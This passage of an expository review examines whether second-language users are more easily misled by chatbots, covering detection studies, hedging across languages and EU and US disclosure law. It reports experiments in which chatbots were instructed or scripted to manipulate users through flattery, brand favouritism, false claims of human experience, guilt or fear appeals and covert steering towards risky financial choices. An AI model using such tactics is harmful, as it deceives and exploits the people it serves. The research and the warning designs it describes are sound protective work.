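Recognising an AI is also a different task from recognising a falsehood, and chatbot users usually know already that they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who had seen no label still knew this. The man who is short of rent knows it too, but he may not realise that the chatbot's answer favours a lender.

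### Local knowledge and AI-written news

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked people to tell true news articles from false ones. They took ten genuine articles from South African news outlets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a false version of each that kept the tone and length. One true article reported a police commissioner's claim that senior officers were working with a crime syndicate. The false version added unnamed insiders who said the commissioner was acting out of spite after missing a promotion.

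The participants were 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities, including Germans, Bulgarians and Zimbabweans. They rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Every article was in English, and the study did not measure anyone's proficiency, so either group may have included many second-language readers.

In the study, South Africans were better at recognising true news about their country and worse at recognising fake news. Both differences follow from the South Africans' greater trust, which is clear when the reported errors are converted back into ratings.

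| Participants | Average rating of true articles | Average rating of fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South African | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

The South Africans rated both real and fake articles higher than the other group did. Neither group could tell the two kinds apart, and both found the fake articles slightly more believable than the real ones. The South Africans resembled the trusting imaginary reader B rather than A, but unlike either group, A and B can tell true from false fairly well.

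South Africans cited personal knowledge of a topic just as often with wrong answers as with right ones, which is evidence against the idea that local knowledge protects people. Someone can know the country well without knowing whether a particular commissioner missed a promotion. Knowing roughly what payday loans cost would probably help more with the loan answer, because prices are general facts that the reader can compare with the answer.

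The outsiders relied more on style, but they cited writing quality more often with wrong answers (26.9%) than with right ones (22.1%), as one might expect when a model has copied the style of real journalism. They cited logical coherence more often with right answers (20.0%) than with wrong ones (11.7%), though this cue didn't help the South Africans. With 33 outsiders and ten pairs of articles, these patterns are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that readers without local knowledge rely on the surface cues that a model can most easily fake.

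### What Gemini could persuade people to do

Unlike a news article, a chatbot can also reply to the reader. Akbulut and colleagues tested such conversations on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of country (Britain, the United States or India) and subject (public policy, finance or health).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate their support for a policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, but in one version it was told to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other it was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances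 to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers used another language model to count manipulative cues, and only in the policy conversations. At least one of the eight cues they looked for appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. The next table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

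| Subject | Flip cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, talking to Gemini changed many more minds than reading the cards, but telling it to manipulate people added little. Across all subjects and outcomes, the two versions of Gemini differed reliably in only three of twelve comparisons. Much of Gemini's influence may therefore have been ordinary persuasion, which isn't deception, or a one-sided choice of facts. A reader who recognised every appeal to guilt would still have been exposed to most of that influence.

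Some blatant tactics may even have backfired. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But if people resist pressure they can see, a second-language user who misses the pressure might lose that protection. Or the user might not feel the pressure, as can happen with hints.

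Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the model had offered "a balanced and objective perspective", which gives some idea of what they noticed. When the model had instructions to manipulate them, the average was 3.5 in both policy and finance, above the midpoint. In health, where the model was least persuasive, the average was 2.6. Participants may have noticed the slant in health, but they also found that chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, and either could explain why it changed fewer minds.

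Expert judgment isn't a dependable standard either. When the researchers checked their automated judge on borderline examples, ordinary raters and experts agreed with each other no better than chance. A study of whether second-language users overlook manipulation would first have to establish which examples were manipulative.

#### Why the Indian results don't settle the premise

Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while outcomes in Britain and the United States differed reliably from each other in only five of twelve. These comparisons combine everyone in a country, including those who only read the flip cards, so they don't show whether the chatbot's influence differed or whether people in India are easier or harder to manipulate.

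Suppose 20% of British participants signed a petition after reading the cards and 30% after talking to the chatbot, while in India the figures were 40% and 50%. Indian participants would sign far more often, but the chatbot would have added ten percentage points in both countries. Showing a difference in susceptibility would require comparing those increases, which the paper doesn't report by country.

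The differences between countries don't all run in the same direction. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to commit to some action. The paper prints the Indian materials in English but doesn't state the language of the conversations. The study also didn't measure English proficiency, and country is a poor substitute for it because India has many fluent English speakers and Britain has many people still learning.

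In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The participants had chosen to take part and had only a small bonus to lose. Someone whose rent is due has more reason both to check an answer and to hope that it is true.

### Steering that users don't notice

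Two experiments from 2026 examined more closely whether people notice a chatbot's tactics. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In each task, the chatbot was scripted to use five "dark patterns", which are ways of steering users that may go against their interests. It flattered people, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in topics they hadn't asked about and gave harmful advice. In one case it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and gave a cheaper, better-reviewed rival a single flat sentence.

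Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a scripted tactic. Participants flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77.0% of the time. They flagged claims of human experience most often, but still only 14.0% of the time, and followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

Some participants may have noticed a tactic and not bothered to press the button, and accepting a suggestion after a compliment is often harmless. The hotel example is clearer because participants could look up the ratings and prices. The researchers also checked a sample of the messages and confirmed that most of the intended tactics were present. The study excluded people who didn't speak English, so language barriers probably don't explain such poor results.

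As with lie detection, these scores are so low that second-language users could hardly do much worse at noticing the tactics. People who were better at judging misinformation flagged slightly more of the tactics, but they followed just as many of the suggestions. Second-language users could therefore be easier or harder to steer than other users, even if they notice just as little.

People can also mistake manipulation for good service. In *Power of Words* (2025), a chatbot used conversational tactics to draw out private information. Users didn't notice this, and often took the tactics as signs of a capable, friendly assistant. They praised its clarity and called it polite, patient and warm. This kind of manipulation might appeal even more to people working in a second language, who have particular reason to value clarity and patience, though the study doesn't test that.

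People do notice very crude manipulation. When Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a manipulative chatbot on 12 people in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, it was often so blatant that they recognised the manipulation unaided. One participant sensed that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the interface named the tactic. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment, in which 488 people in the United States asked it for advice. It secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money.

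About half of the participants saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, tags marked manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open an explanation with the relevant words highlighted. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that a well-timed warning reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, even though they didn't flag any more of the tactics.

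Both results suggest that people can be protected before they are good at spotting manipulation. That matters for second-language users, who would otherwise need to learn to notice subtle cues in a chatbot's language. But neither study tested whether these users would understand the warnings. A tag such as "cognitive pressure" might mean little to someone with B1 English. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tried making people write a reply to each warning, but this didn't reliably reduce the number of suggestions they followed. Writing replies would be even more of a burden in a second language.

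It is also unclear how much of the 78% reflects better judgment. Smith and colleagues gave everyone a manipulative chatbot, so a warning that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell good advice from bad. The tags were also unusually accurate because they came from the chatbot's plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately about the tactics, and an automated classifier's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

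### The missing experiment

No known experiment has compared how first- and second-language users respond to the same misleading chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Dankova's study of GPT-2, which included the right readers but didn't use the relevant questions, and from recent chatbot studies, which used better questions but didn't compare readers by language. The second premise is therefore plausible, though not directly tested, for deception that depends on content, such as a missing price.

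A good test would recruit people living in the same country, with similar education and lengths of residence, and measure their English with a proper exam. It would need a large group at B1 level as well as advanced and first-language speakers. Everyone would read both honest and misleading answers about topics such as loans and supplements. Some misleading answers would contain a false statement, while others would rely on an omission, a hint or pressure. Participants would say what they believed (what the loan costs, for instance) and then decide whether to stake part of their payment on the advice. Including honest answers would let researchers distinguish between difficulty spotting misleading answers and a general tendency to trust.

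The test wouldn't have to be enormous. If individual d′ scores varied as much as they did in Akehurst and colleagues' border check, where the standard deviation was about 0.65, then a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 between two groups would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.65² / 0.2² ≈ 166

people in each group. A gap of 0.2 is a third of the difference between readers A and C.

To test the levelling argument, the researchers would also write a polished and a clumsy version of each misleading answer. If the argument is right, the gap between first- and second-language readers should be smaller for the polished version. Detecting a change of 0.2 in the gap would take about 330 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,300 in all, still far fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

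Some of the second-language participants should read the answers in their first language. If they then did as well as first-language English readers, the language would be the problem, and translation might fix it. If they still missed the high cost of the loan, they probably didn't know what such loans cost. Another version of each answer could state the missing fact, such as the annual rate. If second-language readers of that version did as well as first-language readers, a chatbot could give everyone the rate without having to work out who was reading in a second language.

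## Hedging: does expressed uncertainty reach the reader?

If a chatbot has no reliable figure for a loan's annual rate, honesty requires it to say so, but that protects a borrower who is short of rent only if it leads him to check the rate. A hedge can fail because its wording doesn't match how often the model is right, or because the reader misunderstands it even when the wording does match.

### Matching the facts and matching the reader

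Suppose a model says that a lender is "likely" to approve an application, and 70% of its statements containing that word turn out to be true. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites two older studies in which people took "likely" to mean about 70%, so the wording fits the model's accuracy. But a reader who takes it to mean 50% will underestimate his chances, and one who reads it correctly as 70% may still promise his landlord the money. A hedge therefore works as a safeguard only if it is calibrated both to accuracy, meaning how often the model is right, and to readers, meaning what people do after reading it.

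Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave multiple-choice questions to nine models, all available in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained either a hedge or a strengthener (an expression of certainty). When the prompt asked for one or the other, most of the models used strengtheners more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

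The researchers then showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People said they would rely on answers that expressed confidence nearly 90% of the time, and on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", almost as often. They chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time. Readers apparently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. The researchers didn't vary language or proficiency, but someone who overlooks a hedge in a second language would presumably treat the answer as a plain one.

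### The same readers in two languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) is the most relevant study of hedging because each participant judged a chatbot's wording in two languages. To collect the wording, Rathi et al. had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and comment on how sure they were, as in "I think it might be A". Each prompt included ten examples, five certain and five uncertain, with phrases that speakers of the language had supplied.

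Three people per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, with 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases. The ratings suggest that translating hedges word for word is risky. The German "wahrscheinlich" ("probably") counted as weak, while the French "probablement" and the English "it is likely" counted as moderate. GPT-4o also expressed less certainty in Japanese, where 59% of its comments were weak, than in English, where 96% were moderate or strong.

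The researchers then recruited 45 bilinguals for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak phrases in it. Participants saw 30 items in English and 30 in their other language. Each item showed a difficult geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and the first words of the chatbot's response. Participants chose whether to use the response or look the answer up later. They never saw the answer, so they had only the phrase to judge by.

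To estimate how often people would accept confident errors, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × share of strengthened answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this gives 0.663 × 0.1126 ≈ 7.5% in English and 0.789 × 0.1485 ≈ 11.7% in Japanese.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on a strengthener | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
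| GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Of the answers that GPT-4o worded confidently, about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese were wrong answers that a reader would accept. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 25% and 55%.

GPT-4o's extra risk in Japanese comes more from the model's lower accuracy than from readers' greater reliance on strengtheners. The risk would still have been nearly 10% if people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as often as on English ones, and about 9% if GPT-4o had been as accurate in Japanese as in English.

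How readers interpret the wording matters more for hedging. The bilinguals relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones when the answers contained any marker of certainty, including a hedge. Hedges still had some effect, since people in every language relied less on hedged answers than on answers with strengtheners. But GPT-4o's heavier hedging in Japanese did not make readers correspondingly careful, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge is weak evidence of doubt. French hedges worked about as well as English ones, and German speakers relied less on answers with strengtheners in German than in English.

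This doesn't prove that people end up with more false beliefs in Japanese. The risk measure covers only answers with a strengthener and doesn't account for how common those answers are. GPT-4o used strengtheners in 42% of its English comments. If it used them in fewer than about 27% of its Japanese comments, readers would accept fewer confident errors per hundred comments in Japanese, though they might accept more hedged errors. The English figures may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers dropped answers that lacked the requested comment. GPT-4o included it in only 29% of its English answers, compared with 77% of its Japanese answers.

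All the participants reported at least C1 proficiency, so the differences reflect the language of the answer and not a poor command of it. The Japanese bilinguals seem to have learned that hedges mean more in English. Someone with B1 English might not have learned this yet and might discount an English "I think" as readily as a Japanese one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Newer models

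The models in that study date from 2024, and no known newer study has repeated the reliance test across languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence matched accuracy in 25 current open-weight models across 14 languages. These were decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing a reply. On average, their accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

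Suppose a company accepts an answer only if the model's confidence score is above a cut-off that gives 95% accuracy in English. The same cut-off would give 93.6% accuracy in German and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers would be twice as high in Tamil as in English. A chatbot that chose its hedges from these confidence scores would hedge too little in Tamil, even if every reader understood the hedges perfectly.

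However, models aren't always overconfident outside English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a Llama model judged the difficulty of French texts more accurately than that of English texts (94.7% vs. 88.7%), but gave lower confidence ratings in French (7.6 vs. 8.0 on a nine-point scale).

Current models also seem to interpret English probability words roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave slightly higher probabilities for most of them. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51% for the models and 37% for people. People disagree about this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%. The test covered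 only English, and a model that interprets "likely" as people do can still use it at the wrong times.

### What people take "likely" to mean

International accounting standards use words such as "probable" and "remote", so accountants in different countries need to agree on what these words mean. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American accountants to put percentages on the English terms. German-speaking accountants did the same for either the English terms or the official German translations.

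The comparison among the German speakers is the most useful because it varies the language they read in while keeping their first language and profession the same. On average, they put "virtually certain" at 86% in English but its German translation at 92%, which was also the American figure. The English and German versions differed reliably for only four expressions, all at the extremes of the scale. Extreme words may therefore seem less extreme in a second language, while milder ones such as "likely" are understood about as well as their translations.

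English proficiency made no significant difference among the 62 German speakers who read the English terms, some of whom rated their comprehension as only satisfactory or rudimentary. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Country and first language seemed to matter more, since the German speakers differed from the Americans on nine of the 16 English terms and usually gave lower numbers. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) later found that using a foreign language also changed how people interpreted such terms, but reduced bias when they estimated probabilities.

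Differences can be much larger when people read in their own languages. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, studied the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. In two studies, one with psychology students and one with people in parks in London and Jinan, the median Chinese interpretations were 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely".

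The Chinese students also disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their answers spanned 26 percentage points on average, against 13 for the British students. Only 6% of the Chinese students ranked all seven terms in the intended order, and only 37% of the British students did. The official Chinese report translated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible", and about half of the Chinese students gave that word a probability of zero. Language and country varied together in these studies, and nobody read in a second language, so they don't show whether a Chinese speaker who sees "likely" in English would think of 50% or 70%.

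### More hedges, or plainer ones

To make hedges work better for second-language users, a designer could add more of them, word them more plainly, put numbers beside them, or have the chatbot answer in the user's first language. The evidence is strongest for adding numbers and weakest for adding more hedges.

Hedges are useful only if they separate doubtful answers from reliable ones. Adding more of them might help a reader who misses one "may" to notice the next, and might prompt people to check answers, but hedging too many reliable answers makes the hedges less informative. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, its hedged answers are right 40% of the time and the others 93% of the time, so the hedged ones are worth checking. If the model instead hedges 90 answers, including all 20 wrong ones, the hedged answers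 are right 78% of the time, almost the same as its answers overall. Readers would then be sensible to ignore the hedges, as the Japanese results suggest they do.

Extra hedges could also put people off good answers, and developers may find it hard to train models to hedge more. Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose ratings help train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

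Plainer hedges limit the model to a few phrases that people interpret in similar ways. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that could help, which matches a model's confidence to a phrase using the average probability people assign to that phrase. A designer could leave out words such as "possible", whose meaning readers disagree on, and negative phrases, which can draw attention to the wrong thing. In an experiment reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people explained negative phrases with reasons something wouldn't happen, even when the phrases conveyed about the same probability as positive ones. "Extra fees are unlikely" might therefore reassure the man who needs rent money, while "there is a small chance of extra fees" would keep his mind on the fees.

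Even first-language readers can misread elaborate hedges. During the London study, a participant was overheard saying that she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. Anyone who learned English later could easily make the same mistake. But no known experiment has tested whether plainer hedges help second-language users, and it's unclear how often learners miss small words such as "may".

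The main drawback of plainer hedges is that a short list can't express every shade of doubt. Each language would also need its own list, since German "wahrscheinlich" is weaker than French "probablement". For the loan answer, it may be best to replace the hedge with full sentences: "I don't know what this lender charges. Ask for the yearly cost before you apply." A B1 reader can follow these words and learn from them what the chatbot doesn't know and what to do about it.

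### Numbers beside words

Adding a number to an uncertainty term can help readers interpret it more consistently. The largest test of this used IPCC statements with 25 samples of people across 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the statements gave a numerical range beside each term, as in "likely (greater than 66%)", people's interpretations moved closer to the official meanings and varied less across languages. Psychologist Michael Smithson, one of the researchers, says in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* that adding numbers "didn't cure the problem but it did help".

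These readers were not using a second language either, but the result should apply fairly well to people who are, because digits look the same in most of the languages people use with chatbots.

Numbers seem to help less when they describe a chatbot's own confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included a label such as "high confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). Percentages did not produce a reliably bigger difference than the other formats, and people trusted answers with percentages less than those with labels. The experiment didn't vary language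 or proficiency.

Interviews with eight other chatbot users suggest why. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If "85% confident" confuses people who use chatbots weekly or daily, it will probably confuse second-language users too.

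The climate ranges, by contrast, described how probable an event was. For the loan answer, "about 7 in 10 applicants are approved" should work better than "I am 70% confident that you will be approved", because it makes clear that the figure counts applicants. But a chatbot may not have such a figure, and an invented one would mislead more than a vague word. A confidence score doesn't solve this problem, especially in Tamil. Scores in Tamil, Swahili and Thai are the most inflated relative to accuracy.

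### Answering in the user's first language

A chatbot that answers in the user's first language removes most of the difficulty of reading and most of the risk that the user will overlook a hedge. Extreme words can also regain their force in the first language, as "virtually certain" did for the German accountants. But Rathi and colleagues' results show that using the first language won't always make people more careful. Switching from English to their first language would probably make Japanese speakers rely more on hedged answers and German speakers rely less on strengthened ones.

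The main drawback is a loss of accuracy, which varies greatly by language. The models that Du and colleagues tested lost less than two percentage points in German, Spanish, French and Malay compared with English, but 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. The loss also varies by model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The tested models were mid-sized and open, so the largest commercial ones may lose less. But the measured losses may be too low, because some of the test questions were machine-translated, and the models answered those more accurately than human-translated ones.

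If a misunderstood answer does as much harm as a wrong one, a typical model from this group should answer a Tamil speaker in Tamil once they misunderstand more than about eight in a hundred English answers. With a Qwen3.8 model, the threshold would be about 15 or more. For a speaker of Spanish or Malay, it would be only two in a hundred, a rate that is plausible for almost anyone at B1 level in English. The chatbot would still have to choose its hedges in the new language instead of translating them, or it might turn "unlikely" into "impossible", as the IPCC's translators did.

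## Disclosure and limits on manipulation in current rules

An answer can be well hedged and in the borrower's first language and still mislead him if a lender paid for the recommendation. Disclosure should tell users that they are dealing with an AI, whom it serves, and which parts of its answers are advertising. The borrower almost certainly knows he is using an AI, but he can't detect the lender's payment by reading closely. Neither could a native speaker, because a paid recommendation can use the same words as an unpaid one. A badly made notice can put second-language users at a disadvantage they didn't have without it.

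A notice can fail because of its language, wording or timing. A chatbot may reply in Polish while the small print under the text box stays in English. "Includes partner content" is a common way to announce advertising, but someone with B1 English may know "partner" only as a spouse or a colleague. If the notice appears only once, when a user starts asking about a visa form, they may have forgotten it by the time the conversation turns to loans 20 messages later.

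### Whether AI labels change minds

Telling people that an AI wrote something doesn't reliably make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels didn't significantly change that effect.

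Other experiments did find that disclosure had an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when the label named an AI rather than a health authority as the source. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human expert. In a third, participants were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. But disclosing the AI source made little difference when a message matched the reader's personality.

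Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. People can dislike a source, or rate its argument as weak, and still move towards its conclusion. It's also unclear whether a label should make a message less persuasive. Readers who discount an AI's sound argument because of the label are worse off, as they can be after a general warning.

These labels also identified only the author of a message. A disclosure such as "this lender pays us to recommend it" would give the reader a specific reason to compare prices, while "an AI wrote this" contains no information about the loan. Smith and colleagues, and separately Poonsiriwong and colleagues, tested more specific warnings that appeared during the conversation, and these weakened the chatbot's influence. That is indirect evidence for putting a disclosure next to the sentence it concerns.

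No known experiment has shown second-language users the same label in each of their languages, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show B1 readers the loan answer in English, with a label that says either "Sponsored" or "This lender pays us", in either English or the reader's first language. They could then ask the readers who paid for the recommendation. Some readers should see unpaid recommendations for comparison.

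### What European law requires a chatbot to disclose

The main disclosure duty for chatbots in Europe is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces in full. Companies that provide a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and distinguishable and come no later than the first interaction. The article contains no rule about which language the information should be in.

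According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, but they got no extra time to meet the disclosure duty.

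The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend plain labels, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", and simplified wording for children and people with lower digital literacy. Under the guidelines, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs".

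Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for vulnerable people, including those with lower literacy, and for subjects on which users are more likely to be misled, such as financial advice. A chatbot that gives advice about loans would therefore probably have to remind all users, however good their English, because in this case the need for reminders depends on the subject rather than the user.

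The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) say little about language. A company that wants to skip the notice because it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI should consider "linguistic factors" in its likely audience. If that audience includes children, a footnote calls for notices in the official language of the country where the company offers the service. There is no equivalent provision for adults, although the guidelines' official page offers the document in 23 languages.

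A rule requiring notices for adults to be in the official language would help a Pole in Warsaw whose chatbot displays its notices in English, but not a Syrian there who reads English better than Polish. The guidelines contain a more useful standard: the notice must be easy for the person concerned to understand. A regulator could reasonably decide that an English notice fails this test if most of the audience reads English badly.

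Article 50 does less to ensure that users know whom a chatbot serves. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and negotiating, must disclose the person they are acting for. If a lender's agent negotiated with the man, it would have to name the lender. It is less clear whether this duty covers a general chatbot that recommends a lender for a fee, because the lender is arguably just an advertiser. Consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions, is more likely to apply there.

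### Whether limited proficiency counts as a vulnerability

The AI Act also bans some kinds of influence. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended it. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone against manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't have that condition, so it matters who counts as vulnerable.

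The best argument that limited proficiency doesn't qualify is that the list leaves it out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that the ban doesn't cover exploiting people who are vulnerable for other reasons. They also distinguish exploiting a disability from failing to design for it. An app that a blind person can't use is inaccessible, but it doesn't exploit blindness. By the same reasoning, a chatbot doesn't exploit limited proficiency merely by writing difficult English.

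A counterargument is that people with limited proficiency in a language are often in a social situation that the ban does cover. The guidelines mention ethnic minorities, migrants and refugees, and accept that temporary circumstances such as migration status or over-indebtedness can count. They also warn about proxies, which are characteristics that stand in for a protected one, as a postcode can for poverty. A chatbot that promoted expensive loans more heavily to people who made typical learners' mistakes in English would in effect be targeting migrants. One of the guidelines' examples is a chatbot that identifies migrants' discontent and uses it to push them towards extremism.

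Limited proficiency alone therefore probably falls outside the ban, but using it to find or exploit migrants could fall within it. Article 5(1)(b) would not protect a Danish executive with B1 English. It might protect the man who is short of rent, but mainly because of his finances. His case is close to the guidelines' example of targeting people in severe financial difficulty with predatory products, which would apply equally to a native speaker. Even then, someone would have to show that the chatbot exploited his situation and that significant harm was likely, and one bland answer about fees might not be enough.

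No court seems to have tested any of this. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree on when authorities could start enforcing it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, probably because the Act's provisions on penalties took effect then. It also reports that no regulator had announced any action a year after the ban began. Most of the governments consulted for the Commission's report saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because they had so little experience with it.

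### Consumer law and the language of the deal

Consumer law has dealt with language for longer, and in Europe it does so mostly through a standard based on the ordinary consumer rather than the vulnerable one. The main EU law against unfair selling is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Its test is usually how a practice would affect the average consumer. The preamble, as reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this person as reasonably well informed and observant, "taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors". If a seller aims at a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group instead. A lender that advertised in simple English to recent immigrants would have to consider how an average recent immigrant would understand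 "some fees can apply".

The directive has a separate test for vulnerable consumers, which *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) describes as a corrective to the average-consumer standard. The test covers an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could have foreseen the effect. The preamble introduces these characteristics with "such as", which leaves room for others, but the article itself does not, and neither mentions language. Credulity would be a poor basis for including second-language users, since some studies suggest that they are warier than native speakers.

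Kaprou argues that the directive's standard can't include vulnerability caused by temporary circumstances. That reading might exclude a newcomer whose English is improving. The guidelines on the AI Act, however, accept some temporary situations.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed repealing the directive in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. The European Parliament and the national governments still have to take positions on it, so the directive remains law for now.

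American rules are often more concrete about language. Where the law requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission's policy is that it should be in the main language of the publication carrying the advertisement. For advertisements elsewhere, it should be in the language of the target audience, which is ordinarily the main language of the advertisement. The FTC similarly advises people who promote products on social media to disclose the payment in Spanish if they make the recommendation in Spanish. Its rule on door-to-door sales requires a contract or receipt in the language of the sales pitch.

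California goes further in section 1632 of its Civil Code, which requires a business that negotiates certain agreements mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to provide a translation in that language before the customer signs. These agreements include personal loans and home rentals, and a customer who doesn't get the translation can cancel. The business doesn't have to provide one if the customer brings their own interpreter. A translation app presumably wouldn't count, because the law defines an interpreter as an adult who is fluent in both languages.

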